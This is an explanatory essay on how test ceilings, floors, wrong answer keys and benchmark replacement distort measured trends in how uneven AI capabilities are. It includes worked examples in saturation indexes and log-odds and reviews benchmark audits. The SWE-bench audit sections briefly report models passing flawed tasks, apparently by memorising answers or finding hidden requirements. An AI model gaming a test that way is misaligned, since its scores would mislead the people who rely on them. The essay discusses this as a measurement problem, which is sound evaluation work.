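# How test ceilings and test replacement distort trends in the unevenness of AI capabilities

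## What it means for AI capabilities to become more or less even

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others. The best models of 2025 could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school students, but still misread analog clocks about half the time. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The term comes from a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of the line between what AI can and cannot do, as Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts.

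People usually use test scores to judge whether AI capabilities are becoming more or less even. But scores stop rising once models get nearly everything right, and researchers then replace the test with a harder one. Either event can make a model look more or less even when its relative strengths have not changed.

### From test scores to a profile

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a benchmark's two main parts as a test dataset, separate from the model's training data, and a metric that summarizes performance on it, usually as a single number. This number is often the percentage of tasks the model gets right. The test can run without human involvement, so developers can easily repeat it and compare one model with the next.

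Most benchmarks cover one domain, a field of ability such as mathematics, coding or visual reasoning. A model's scores in several domains, all from the same date, form a capability profile. An analyst can also build a profile from the scores of the best available model in each domain. The benchmarks used to build a profile are its test portfolio.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives such a profile for two of OpenAI's language models. It scores them in ten domains taken from a theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth up to ten points, and full marks in all ten represent the abilities of a well-educated adult.

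| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Spread is how far apart the domain scores in a profile are. The simplest way to measure it is to subtract one domain's score from another's. A fall in spread over time is convergence, and a rise is divergence. Between these two models, the gap between general knowledge and visual processing fell from 8 points to 5, while the gap between mathematics and visual processing rose from 4 to 6. Whether the scores converged or diverged therefore depends on which pair of domains is compared.

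A standard deviation uses every domain, which avoids choosing a pair of domains to compare. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each domain's score and the model's average. GPT-4 averages 2.7 points with a standard deviation of about 2.7, and GPT-5 averages 5.7 points with a standard deviation of about 3.1. By this measure GPT-5 is more uneven, although it does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain.

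How uneven AI capabilities appear also depends on how finely an analyst divides them into domains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, models that carry out long programming jobs with little supervision, speed up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of a finished model. Treating these as two domains gives success rates of 79% and 25%, a gap of 54 percentage points, while combining them with equal weight into one "AI research" domain gives a single score of 52% and no gap.

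The term "jaggedness" often also implies a comparison with people. Because no person is equally good at everything, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern, and proposes a jaggedness index on that basis. A model's raw scores could therefore vary widely with little jaggedness in this sense, if it does badly on the same tasks as people.

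### Full marks and harder tests

Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, both answer all twenty questions correctly on an easy arithmetic test. Ana has been teaching herself algebra, while Ben has only just learned long division. Their scores are identical because twenty is the ceiling, the highest score the test can show. The scores are a proxy for underlying ability, in this case each pupil's real skill at arithmetic, which can keep rising after the score reaches the ceiling.

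Tests also have a floor, which is zero or, on a multiple-choice test, the score expected from blind guessing. Ana and Ben would again get the same score on a university Latin exam, this time at the bottom, even if one knew a little Latin and the other knew none.

A test is saturated when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that nobody can tell the test-takers apart. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one in the same domain is called turnover. If a teacher does this with an arithmetic test, and Ana gets 15 on the new one while Ben gets 6, a nine-mark gap has appeared even though neither of them learned anything that week.

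The comparison so far is between two pupils in one subject, but we can also compare one pupil's marks in two subjects. In September, Ana got 16 out of 20 for arithmetic and 10 for spelling. By spring, her spelling mark had risen to 17, while her arithmetic mark had reached 20 and could rise no further, whether or not she had learned algebra. The gap had halved from six marks to three, so she appeared to be getting more even across the two subjects. When a harder arithmetic paper replaced the old one, she got 15 for arithmetic and 17 for spelling, so her best subject now looked like the weaker one.

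Writing about AI benchmarks mostly concerns the first comparison, between models on one test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. It uses "stagnation" for models that cluster well below that level. If the top models cluster at 40%, for example, they may only need a better training method to score higher.

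People use "convergence" both for rival models drawing level with each other and for a model's abilities becoming more even, so the two are easily confused. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the leading models drew level while their abilities remained uneven. On Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, about 97 points separated the top four models in the previous year's edition, and fewer than 25 did in March 2026. The same report notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think won the olympiad gold medal with 35 points, yet on a test of reading analog clocks the best model scored only 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people.

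Saturation still matters for the comparison between domains, because a domain's score can't rise once it reaches the maximum. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Its mathematics score would be 10 whether it had only just reached the level of a well-educated adult or gone far past it. GPT-4 has zeros in four domains, but it may not have been equally weak in all of them. We therefore can't infer from the rise in the standard deviation of the scores, from 2.7 to 3.1, that the underlying abilities moved apart by a similar amount, or at all.

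### Will the unevenness last?

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says many people expect jaggedness to fade. She sees this expectation in some common ideas about the future. One is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do whatever a person working from home can do, so an employer can use it without rearranging anything. Another is that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner notes that AI could, in principle, pull further ahead where it is already strong, improve evenly across tasks, or catch up where it is weak.

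Toner's case that the hollows may not fill in rests on four differences between tasks.

- Some work is easy to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code, and progress there has been very fast. Nobody has a comparable signal for business strategy, whose results take years to arrive, or for planning a child's summer.
- Some work comes with its context written down. A programmer can paste a code base into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants relies on clumsy web portals, guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to ring for an exception.
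- Some settings contain people who are trying to make the system fail. A scientist using AI in the lab has no such opponent; a military user does.
- Some work is physical, or partly so. An event planner can do much of the job over video but may still need to walk through the venue.

None of this implies that progress will be slow. Toner says plainly that jaggedness could continue even if AI ends up better than people at most things or everything. Tomas Pueyo, whose view Ethan Mollick, in *The Shape of AI*, describes, draws a different lesson from the same possibility. If AI improves fast enough, it may stay relatively bad at running a vending machine and still run one better than any human, in which case the unevenness hardly matters. Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 working paper, doubts that it will be so simple. Models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do, and if that proves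 hard to fix, a superhuman system could still be unable to do a good deal of ordinary work. (It is the domain in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero.)

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name, also think the frontier will probably stay jagged. But they write that today's uneven profiles might be an artifact of "a particular moment in time" if a sufficiently advanced system can direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. Toner questions a similar hope about automated research. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether a system that is excellent at checkable work could use that strength to get good at work that is hard to check.

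The examples used to illustrate jaggedness keep changing. Toner's were that models answered about half the questions on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science problems, yet could not reliably count how many times two lines crossed. By its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI listed the hardest part of GPQA among the tests on which models had reached or approached the human level. In November 2026, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In Mollick's account, the remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors and were harder to describe. One example was a course website that was accurate but joyless until Mollick complained. Mollick now wonders "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last (quoted in Downes (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

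These are arguments about causes, backed by telling examples. A measured trend in spread would be better evidence of what has happened so far, if the measurement were reliable.

### Four cases

Real spread is the distance between a model's underlying abilities, while measured spread is the distance between its scores. The distance between abilities can mean a difference or a ratio. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares the tasks a model has mastered to the pylons of a bridge, with the risk of error growing as the span between pylons gets longer. If a bridge has spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, and doubling the number of pylons cuts them to 1 metre and 4 metres, the difference between them falls from 6 metres to 3, but the long span is still four times the short one. Gans treats this as a case where scaling up makes a model more reliable without making it less jagged,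 whereas someone who measures differences would report convergence. The model is theoretical and isn't evidence about any actual system, but it does mean that an analyst has to choose between differences and ratios before asking whether real spread has grown or shrunk.

With the scale fixed, each kind of spread can rise or fall, which gives four combinations.

| | Measured spread falls | Measured spread rises |
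|---|---|---|
| **Real spread falls** | Abilities converge, and so do the scores | Abilities converge while the scores diverge |
| **Real spread rises** | Abilities diverge while the scores converge | Abilities diverge, and so do the scores |

Ana's spring term is the bottom-left case if her algebra was improving faster than her spelling. The gap in ability widens, but the gap in marks narrows because her algebra marks are already at the ceiling while her spelling marks still rise.

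The top-right case can arise at the bottom of a test's scale. A model may be improving quickly in a weak domain, but if the test is so hard that the score stays at zero, even a slow rise in a stronger domain's score widens the measured gap. Replacing a test can have the same effect. A new and much harder mathematics test may drop the model's mathematics score far below its other scores, just as its weaker domains are catching up.

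Even in the two cases where measured and real spread move in the same direction, the measured change may be much too large or too small, and the agreement can be coincidence. Real spread may also stay the same, in which case any change in measured spread beyond ordinary noise comes from the tests.

An analyst can tell from the scores alone which column of the table applies. Finding the row also requires knowing where the tests' ceilings and floors lie and when one test replaced another.

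## Step one: check each test for a ceiling or a floor

A test has reached its ceiling when better models no longer get better scores. One model's score can't show this, because 95% may leave room for improvement, or the answer key may be wrong on the remaining 5% of the questions. An easy first check is whether the best models still get different scores.

### The saturation index

To put a number on their definition of saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test with the gap that chance alone might produce.

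Write the scores as fractions, s₁ for the best and s₅ for the fifth, and let n be the number of questions. Each score has a standard error, which is roughly how much it would shift if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. For a score s, this is √(s(1 − s)/n^0.5). The two errors combine into one for the gap:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^0.5 + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^0.5 )

The normalised range is the gap divided by this error, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a value from 0.7 to 0.9 high and a value above 0.9 very high.

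Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test of 500 questions.

- The effective number of questions, 500^0.5, is about 22.4.
- The two products s(1 − s) are 0.0475 and 0.0651, which add up to 0.1126.
- Dividing 0.1126 by 22.4 and taking the square root gives an SE of about 0.071.
- R is 0.02/0.071, or about 0.28, and the index is about 0.92.

This test is very highly saturated. The two-point lead is much smaller than the error.

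The exponent of 0.5 is a judgement call. A textbook calculation would use n itself, but benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the few largest to dominate. Using n for the same 500-question test raises R to 1.33 and gives an index of 0.17, which is "low". When the researchers tried this on their own data, the ranking of the tests hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the tests kept the same label. The index is therefore better for ranking tests by how closely their top scores cluster than for deciding whether any single test is finished.

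They applied it to 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI developers' own reports, and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and whether its questions are public. Twenty-nine of the 60 had high or very high saturation. Age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of age is modest. About 43% of the tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend isn't statistically significant by itself. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because having more questions reduces the error, which lowers the index for the same scores.

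Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that tests last longer when their questions are kept secret, but only four of their tests were private, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Open-ended answers didn't help either. Tests written by experts did seem to hold up better than others of the same age.

### Saturated or only stuck

The index does not depend on whether the scores are close to full marks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the test is saturated, and its index is 0.92. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly add new questions, has an even higher index of 0.99, but its top models scored about 79%, so it is stagnant rather than saturated. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where this kind of stagnation can end.

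The formula wrongly gives a higher index when top scores are near the middle of the scale, because the standard error is largest there. With 500 questions, top scores of 50% and 48% give an index of 0.98, which is higher than the index for 95% and 93%. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the real ceiling, since good estimates of that ceiling rarely exist. An analyst needs such an estimate to tell saturation from stagnation.

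The index can also miss a ceiling. If the best model scores 99% and the fifth-best scores 80%, the index is below 0.01, or "very low", because the test still separates the models. But the best model can gain only one more point, so any profile that includes its score has a ceiling in that domain. The index can flag a test for a closer look, but it compares models on one test and doesn't measure how far apart one model's domains are.

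### Wrong answer keys

The effective ceiling is the score a perfect model would get given the test's wrong answer keys and faulty graders. It's often well below 100%.

MMLU is a widely used test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 of its questions. They estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the full test are faulty because the wording is unclear, the key is wrong, or the number of correct options is not exactly one. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score 93.5%. If it matched the key by chance on a quarter of the faulty questions, it would score about 95%. So a model at 93% may have almost no room left to improve its score.

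The errors are also spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions the experts checked were faulty. GPT-4o scored 60% on all the virology questions but 91% when the faulty ones were excluded. In logical fallacies, the same exclusion raised its score only from 88% to 99%, so faulty questions accounted for most of the original 28-point gap between the two subjects. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found a similar contrast between domains. They removed 352 of 600 sampled questions about images as badly posed, but none from two of their three logic tests. Each domain therefore needs its own effective ceiling.

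### Faulty graders

Programs usually grade coding tests. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown.

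OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test so narrow that it rejects correct fixes. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report. Other tests were too broad and checked for features that weren't in the task description.

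The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them, the effective ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

But some models did pass such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case the hidden tests needed a parameter that the task never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A model trained on the answers can score above the effective ceiling, so a score above it is a reason to suspect memorisation. Gema and colleagues raise the same suspicion about MMLU, because in law and formal logic some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

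OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If models failed every broken task, the ceiling would be about 70%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%.

Part of the explanation is that some flaws raise scores. If the hidden tests check too little, an incomplete fix passes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, a 2026 paper on benchmark audits, cites earlier work that found that SWE-bench accepted incorrect fixes for this reason. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Leaving those tasks out still gives a ceiling of only about 76%, so models must be passing some of the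 other tasks that the auditors call broken. The models may remember the answer or guess the missing requirement, or the auditors may have been too strict. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That puts the ceiling between 76% and 85%, which is more consistent with the scores.

### How far to trust an audit

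Estimates of a test's error rate can rise a lot as people check it more carefully. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch first described the benchmark, it reported that second reviews of a sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch's benchmark page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which is about four times the rate Epoch had cautiously assumed.

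A corrected score also depends on which questions the auditors checked. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that part rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, so the model had about 95 right before and 91 after. Nearly all of the rise came from removing questions. The physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, so flawed questions that it happened to pass stayed in. This probably makes the corrected score somewhat too high.

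Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. They kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. For Humanity's Last Exam as a whole, the correction seems smaller than in physics. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports average gains of 7 to 10 points for eight models on a revised version of the exam.

Most tests have no expert audit, but there are ways to find suspect questions with less work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for questions that models with high overall scores tend to miss and weaker models tend to get right, which shouldn't happen on a sound question under the paper's assumptions. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions its statistical methods flagged. Automatic checks will still miss many flaws. *Auditing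 MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested a different set of automatic signals on 373 MMLU questions and caught between two and four of the nine that experts had marked as flawed.

Another clue that an answer key is wrong is that models agree with each other but not with the key. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found 94 questions where the key marked all twelve models wrong and at least eight of them had chosen the same answer. An AI auditor and an AI reviewer rejected the key for 59 of these. Removing every question with a rejected key, 125 in all, raised each model's score by two to three points. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, is also a language model, so it may share some mistakes with the models it was checking.

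Moving to a newer test doesn't always remove old errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks that reuse its material.

Some of the marks that models lose near the top of a test reflect real errors. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from fifteen tests that people regarded as saturated. On most of the tests, bad questions explained more than half of the models' failures, but on most of the cleaned tests, no model got everything right. When the researchers asked which of two events came second, several leading models of January 2025 named the first one more than 85% of the time.

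### Floors

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. The usual correction is (s − g)/(1 − g), where s is the raw score and g is the guessing score. A raw 40% becomes 20%, and a raw 25% becomes zero. This assumes that a model either reliably gets a question right or picks at random, but models can often rule out an option or two, and a misleading option can push their scores below chance. On 100 such questions, random guessing will usually get between 17 and 33 right, so a score of 30% is no evidence of ability.

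A hard test without answer options can keep every model's score close to zero. Before OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, earlier models had solved only 2% of it, according to the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*. Models may have improved considerably at easier mathematics while their FrontierMath scores barely changed. Short tests make this worse because a model that can solve 6% of tasks of a given kind will still score zero on a set of 50 about one time in twenty.

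The saturation index doesn't distinguish a floor from a ceiling. If the best model scores 2% and the fifth-best scores 1% on 500 questions, the index is 0.93, almost the same as in the worked example with scores of 95% and 93%.

A very low score can also come from a broken grader. On PRISM-Physics, three leading models scored between 7.5% and 13%. After Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader and dropped 26 of the 100 questions, the same models scored between 85% and 95%. The original grader followed fixed rules, and such graders can reject a correct answer written in a different form from the reference answer. On PHYBench, another of the six tests, a rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Anyone building a profile from the original PRISM-Physics scores would have concluded that the models were very weak at physics.

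### What to record

For each test in the portfolio, and again at each date, an analyst should write down:

- the version of the test, the number of questions and the type of grader;
- the score of the model in the profile, the first and fifth scores on the leaderboard, and the saturation index;
- the floor;
- the effective ceiling, as a range, or "unknown" if nobody has audited the test;
- who did the audit, and whether they checked all the questions or only the failures;
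- any sign that models have seen the answers, such as a score above the effective ceiling;
- a verdict: usable, near the ceiling, near the floor, or stagnant in between.

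## Step two: work out what a ceiling does to measured spread

When one test is near its ceiling, the score gap between two domains is unreliable. To work out the size and direction of the error, an analyst can build a small model with invented numbers, choose the real spread, and compare the measured spread with it.

### A lead that never changes

Give an AI system one ability in a strong domain and another in a weak domain, both in the same arbitrary units. Each domain has one test, and the score on it is

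score = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is about 2.718. A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability takes the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. The curve keeps flattening towards 100% without reaching it, and it flattens towards zero in the same way at the bottom.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They chose it partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S shape over time and as developers use more computing power. Their version gives each model one overall ability, but here each system has a separate ability in each domain, because otherwise there would be no spread to measure.

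Now let both tests have difficulty 0 and let the strong domain always lead by 2 units. Only the average of the two abilities changes.

| Average ability | Strong domain's score | Weak domain's score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 points |
| −2 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22 points |
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 points |
| 2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22 points |
| 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 points |

Someone who tracked only the score gap would report a long divergence followed by an equally long convergence, even though the system was exactly as uneven at the end as at the start. The standard deviation would show the same pattern, because with two domains it is half the gap.

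The gap rises and falls because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. An extra unit of ability adds almost 25 points near a score of 50%, but less than one point near 99%. The same 2-unit lead therefore produces a large gap when the two scores lie on either side of 50%, and a tiny one when both are close to 0% or both are close to 100%.

### When the gap moves the wrong way

The score gap can shrink even when the strong domain's lead in ability grows. Suppose the weak domain improves from 1 to 3 and the strong domain from 3 to 6, so that the lead grows from 2 units to 3. The weak score rises by 22 points, from 73.1% to 95.3%. The strong score can rise only from 95.3% to 99.8%, although the strong domain improved more. The score gap falls from 22 points to under 5, and the analyst wrongly reports convergence.

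The score gap can't be larger than the distance between the weak score and the ceiling, so once the weak domain reaches 95%, the gap is at most 5 points, no matter how much the strong domain has improved.

The opposite mistake happens as scores leave the floor. Suppose the lead shrinks from 2 units to 1 while average ability rises from −4 to 0. The scores start at 4.7% and 0.7%, a gap of 4 points, and end at 62.2% and 37.8%, a gap of 24 points, so the measured gap grows sixfold even though the real lead has halved.

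### The same problem in schools

Education researchers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. No Child Left Behind, a 2002 US law, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Andrew Ho (2008) showed that gaps in these pass rates, and trends in those gaps, depend on where officials set the pass mark.

Suppose two groups of pupils each have marks that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One group averages 50 and the other 60. A year later both groups have improved by 10 marks, so the real difference between them is still 10.

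| Pass mark | Pass rates in year one | Gap | Pass rates in year two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 31% and 69% | 38 points | 69% and 93% | 24 points |
| 75 | 1% and 7% | 6 points | 7% and 31% | 24 points |

Both columns of pass rates describe the same pupils, but the groups seem to converge with the low pass mark and diverge with the high one.

Whether a score gap shrinks or grows as models improve can depend on how difficult the tests are. If average ability rises from 0 to 2 and the lead stays at 2, the gap on tests of difficulty 0 falls from 46 points to 22. On two tests of difficulty 4, the same progress raises the gap from 4 points to 22. Two analysts could therefore publish opposite trends for the same models, both with correct arithmetic.

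*Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, calls a difference in effects "removable" if it disappears when the analyst changes the scale of the outcome. The rise and fall in the two-domain model is removable because the lead is constant in units of ability. A change is not removable if the weak score overtakes the strong one, because no single rescaling of both scores can undo the crossing. A narrowing gap is also not removable if the weak score rises while the strong score falls, because the gap then narrows on every scale.

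But if both scores rise and the strong domain stays ahead, the gap always narrows on some scales and widens on others. Since new models usually improve in both domains, the direction of the trend often depends on the choice of scale, which the analyst has to defend.

### Stretching the scale with log-odds

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95.3% has 3, and 99.3% has 5. In the two-domain model, converting scores to log-odds exactly reverses the S-shaped curve, so the strong domain's log-odds exceed the weak domain's by 2 in every row of the first table.

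A neat result isn't enough reason to use a scale. *Interpretation of interaction* gives the example of a cube root, which might remove an interaction but would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the original quantity was a volume. Log-odds has a better justification near a ceiling, because it compares failures. A system fails one task in 21 at 95.3% and one in 149 at 99.3%, so a gap of 4 points corresponds to a sevenfold difference in failure rate.

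A real set of scores shows how much the choice can matter. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated 100 templates for school mathematics problems into 15 languages, adapting names, currencies and units, and made 20 versions of each. The comparison is between languages instead of domains, but the arithmetic is the same and, unlike in most comparisons between domains, the underlying problems match. The models tested included seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

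| Parameters (billions) | English | Average of 14 other languages | Score gap | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.6% | 3.0% | 35.7 points | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 56.0% | 17.0% | 39.0 points | 1.8 |
| 3 | 81.5% | 50.7% | 30.8 points | 1.5 |
| 7 | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 points | 1.5 |
| 14 | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11.1 points | 1.3 |
| 32 | 97.4% | 88.5% | 8.9 points | 1.6 |
| 72 | 97.5% | 90.7% | 6.8 points | 1.4 |

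Between the two smallest models, the score gap widens even though the lead in log-odds shrinks, an error caused by the test's floor. From 3 billion parameters to 72 billion, the score gap falls by more than three quarters, while the log-odds lead barely changes. Measured in log-odds, almost all of the catching up happened among the small models.

These figures are rough because the log-odds of an average score is not the same as the average of 14 log-odds, especially when some languages score close to zero. The largest models' English scores are also so high that small changes in them noticeably change the lead. If the 72-billion-parameter model had scored 96.5% in English instead of 97.5%, its lead would be 1.0, and at 98.5% it would be 1.9.

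Enevoldsen and colleagues did a fuller analysis of 46 model set-ups, also in log-odds, that allowed for differences between model families, languages and templates. They found that larger models have a smaller gap between languages with a lot of text on the web and languages with little. A quarter of their scores were above 90%, so they checked whether the ceiling had produced this result. When they kept only the 20 set-ups that scored below 90% in English, the estimated narrowing effect shrank from 0.265 to 0.188. They conclude that the ceiling accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest is real.

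They chose those 20 by English score because deleting every score above 90% would have selected the data by the outcome they were studying, which biases the estimate. An analyst who drops saturated results from a profile risks the same bias.

### What log-odds costs

Converting scores to log-odds stretches the scale near 100%, which also stretches the noise there. With n = 200 questions, the textbook standard error of a score p, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 3.5 points at 50% and only 0.6 points at 99.3%, so the higher score looks far more precise. In log-odds, the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which rises from 0.14 at 50% to 0.87 at 99.3%.

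A score of 99.3% depends on very few mistakes. On 200 questions, a system at that level makes 1.4 mistakes on average. Suppose it gets 199 right in the strong domain and 191 in the weak one. The lead in log-odds is then 2.2. One more mistake in the strong domain reduces it to 1.5, and another reduces it to 1.1. About one time in four, the system will make no mistakes in the strong domain, and its log-odds there will be infinite.

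A common fix for perfect scores is to add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers. A perfect score then has log-odds of 6.0 on a 200-question test and 7.6 on a 1,000-question test. These values depend only on the number of questions, so the analyst can't treat them as measurements of ability.

Standard error bars are least reliable near a ceiling. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the usual interval has zero width when a model gets every question right, which wrongly implies that its ability is known with certainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

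An analyst can calculate the Wilson interval for the score and convert its ends to log-odds. For 199 right answers out of 200, this gives a range from 3.6 to 7.0. For 200 out of 200, the range starts at about 4.0 and has no upper end, so reporting the strong domain's log-odds as "at least 4" is more honest than choosing a single number.

The noise is large enough to hide the divergence in the earlier example, where the lead grew from 2 units to 3. With 200 questions in each test, the standard error of that change is about 1.5, larger than the change. Each test would need about 1,800 questions to reduce the standard error to 0.5. Even then, any errors in the answer keys would distort the log-odds.

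### A few wrong keys undo the remedy

The calculation so far assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. Suppose instead that 3% of the answer keys in each test are wrong and that the system never gets credit on those questions. Every score is then 97% of what it should be.

At average ability 4, the two scores become 96.4% and 92.4%. The gap in points hardly changes, but the lead in log-odds drops from 2 to about 0.8. The same wrong keys reduce the lead only to 1.9 at average ability 0 and 1.6 at average ability 2. So the measured lead in log-odds also shrinks as average ability rises, even with an unlimited number of questions, although the true lead stays at 2.

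This may partly explain why Enevoldsen and colleagues still found a ceiling effect after moving to log-odds. On that scale, a ceiling slightly below 100% would shrink a constant lead, though a ceiling at exactly 100% would not.

If the analyst knows the effective ceiling c, replacing ln(p/(1 − p)) with ln(p/(c − p)) recovers the lead of 2. But this requires a very accurate estimate of c, and benchmark audits are rarely accurate to half a point. In this example the true value is 97%. An estimate of 98% gives a lead of 1.3, and an estimate of 96.5% gives 3.4. At 96% the formula fails because the strong score is above the supposed ceiling.

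Removing the faulty questions is safer than correcting the total for them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looks for them one by one, by estimating each model's ability and then fitting a curve to each question, with its own upper limit on the chance of a correct mark. On a sound but difficult question, the limit is close to 100% and only the strongest models get near it. On questions that a GPT-5.4 check had labelled as having the wrong answer key, the fitted limit was usually close to the guessing rate, so more ability brought almost no improvement. Counting how many models failed each question would not separate the two kinds, because they differ in this limit rather than in difficulty.

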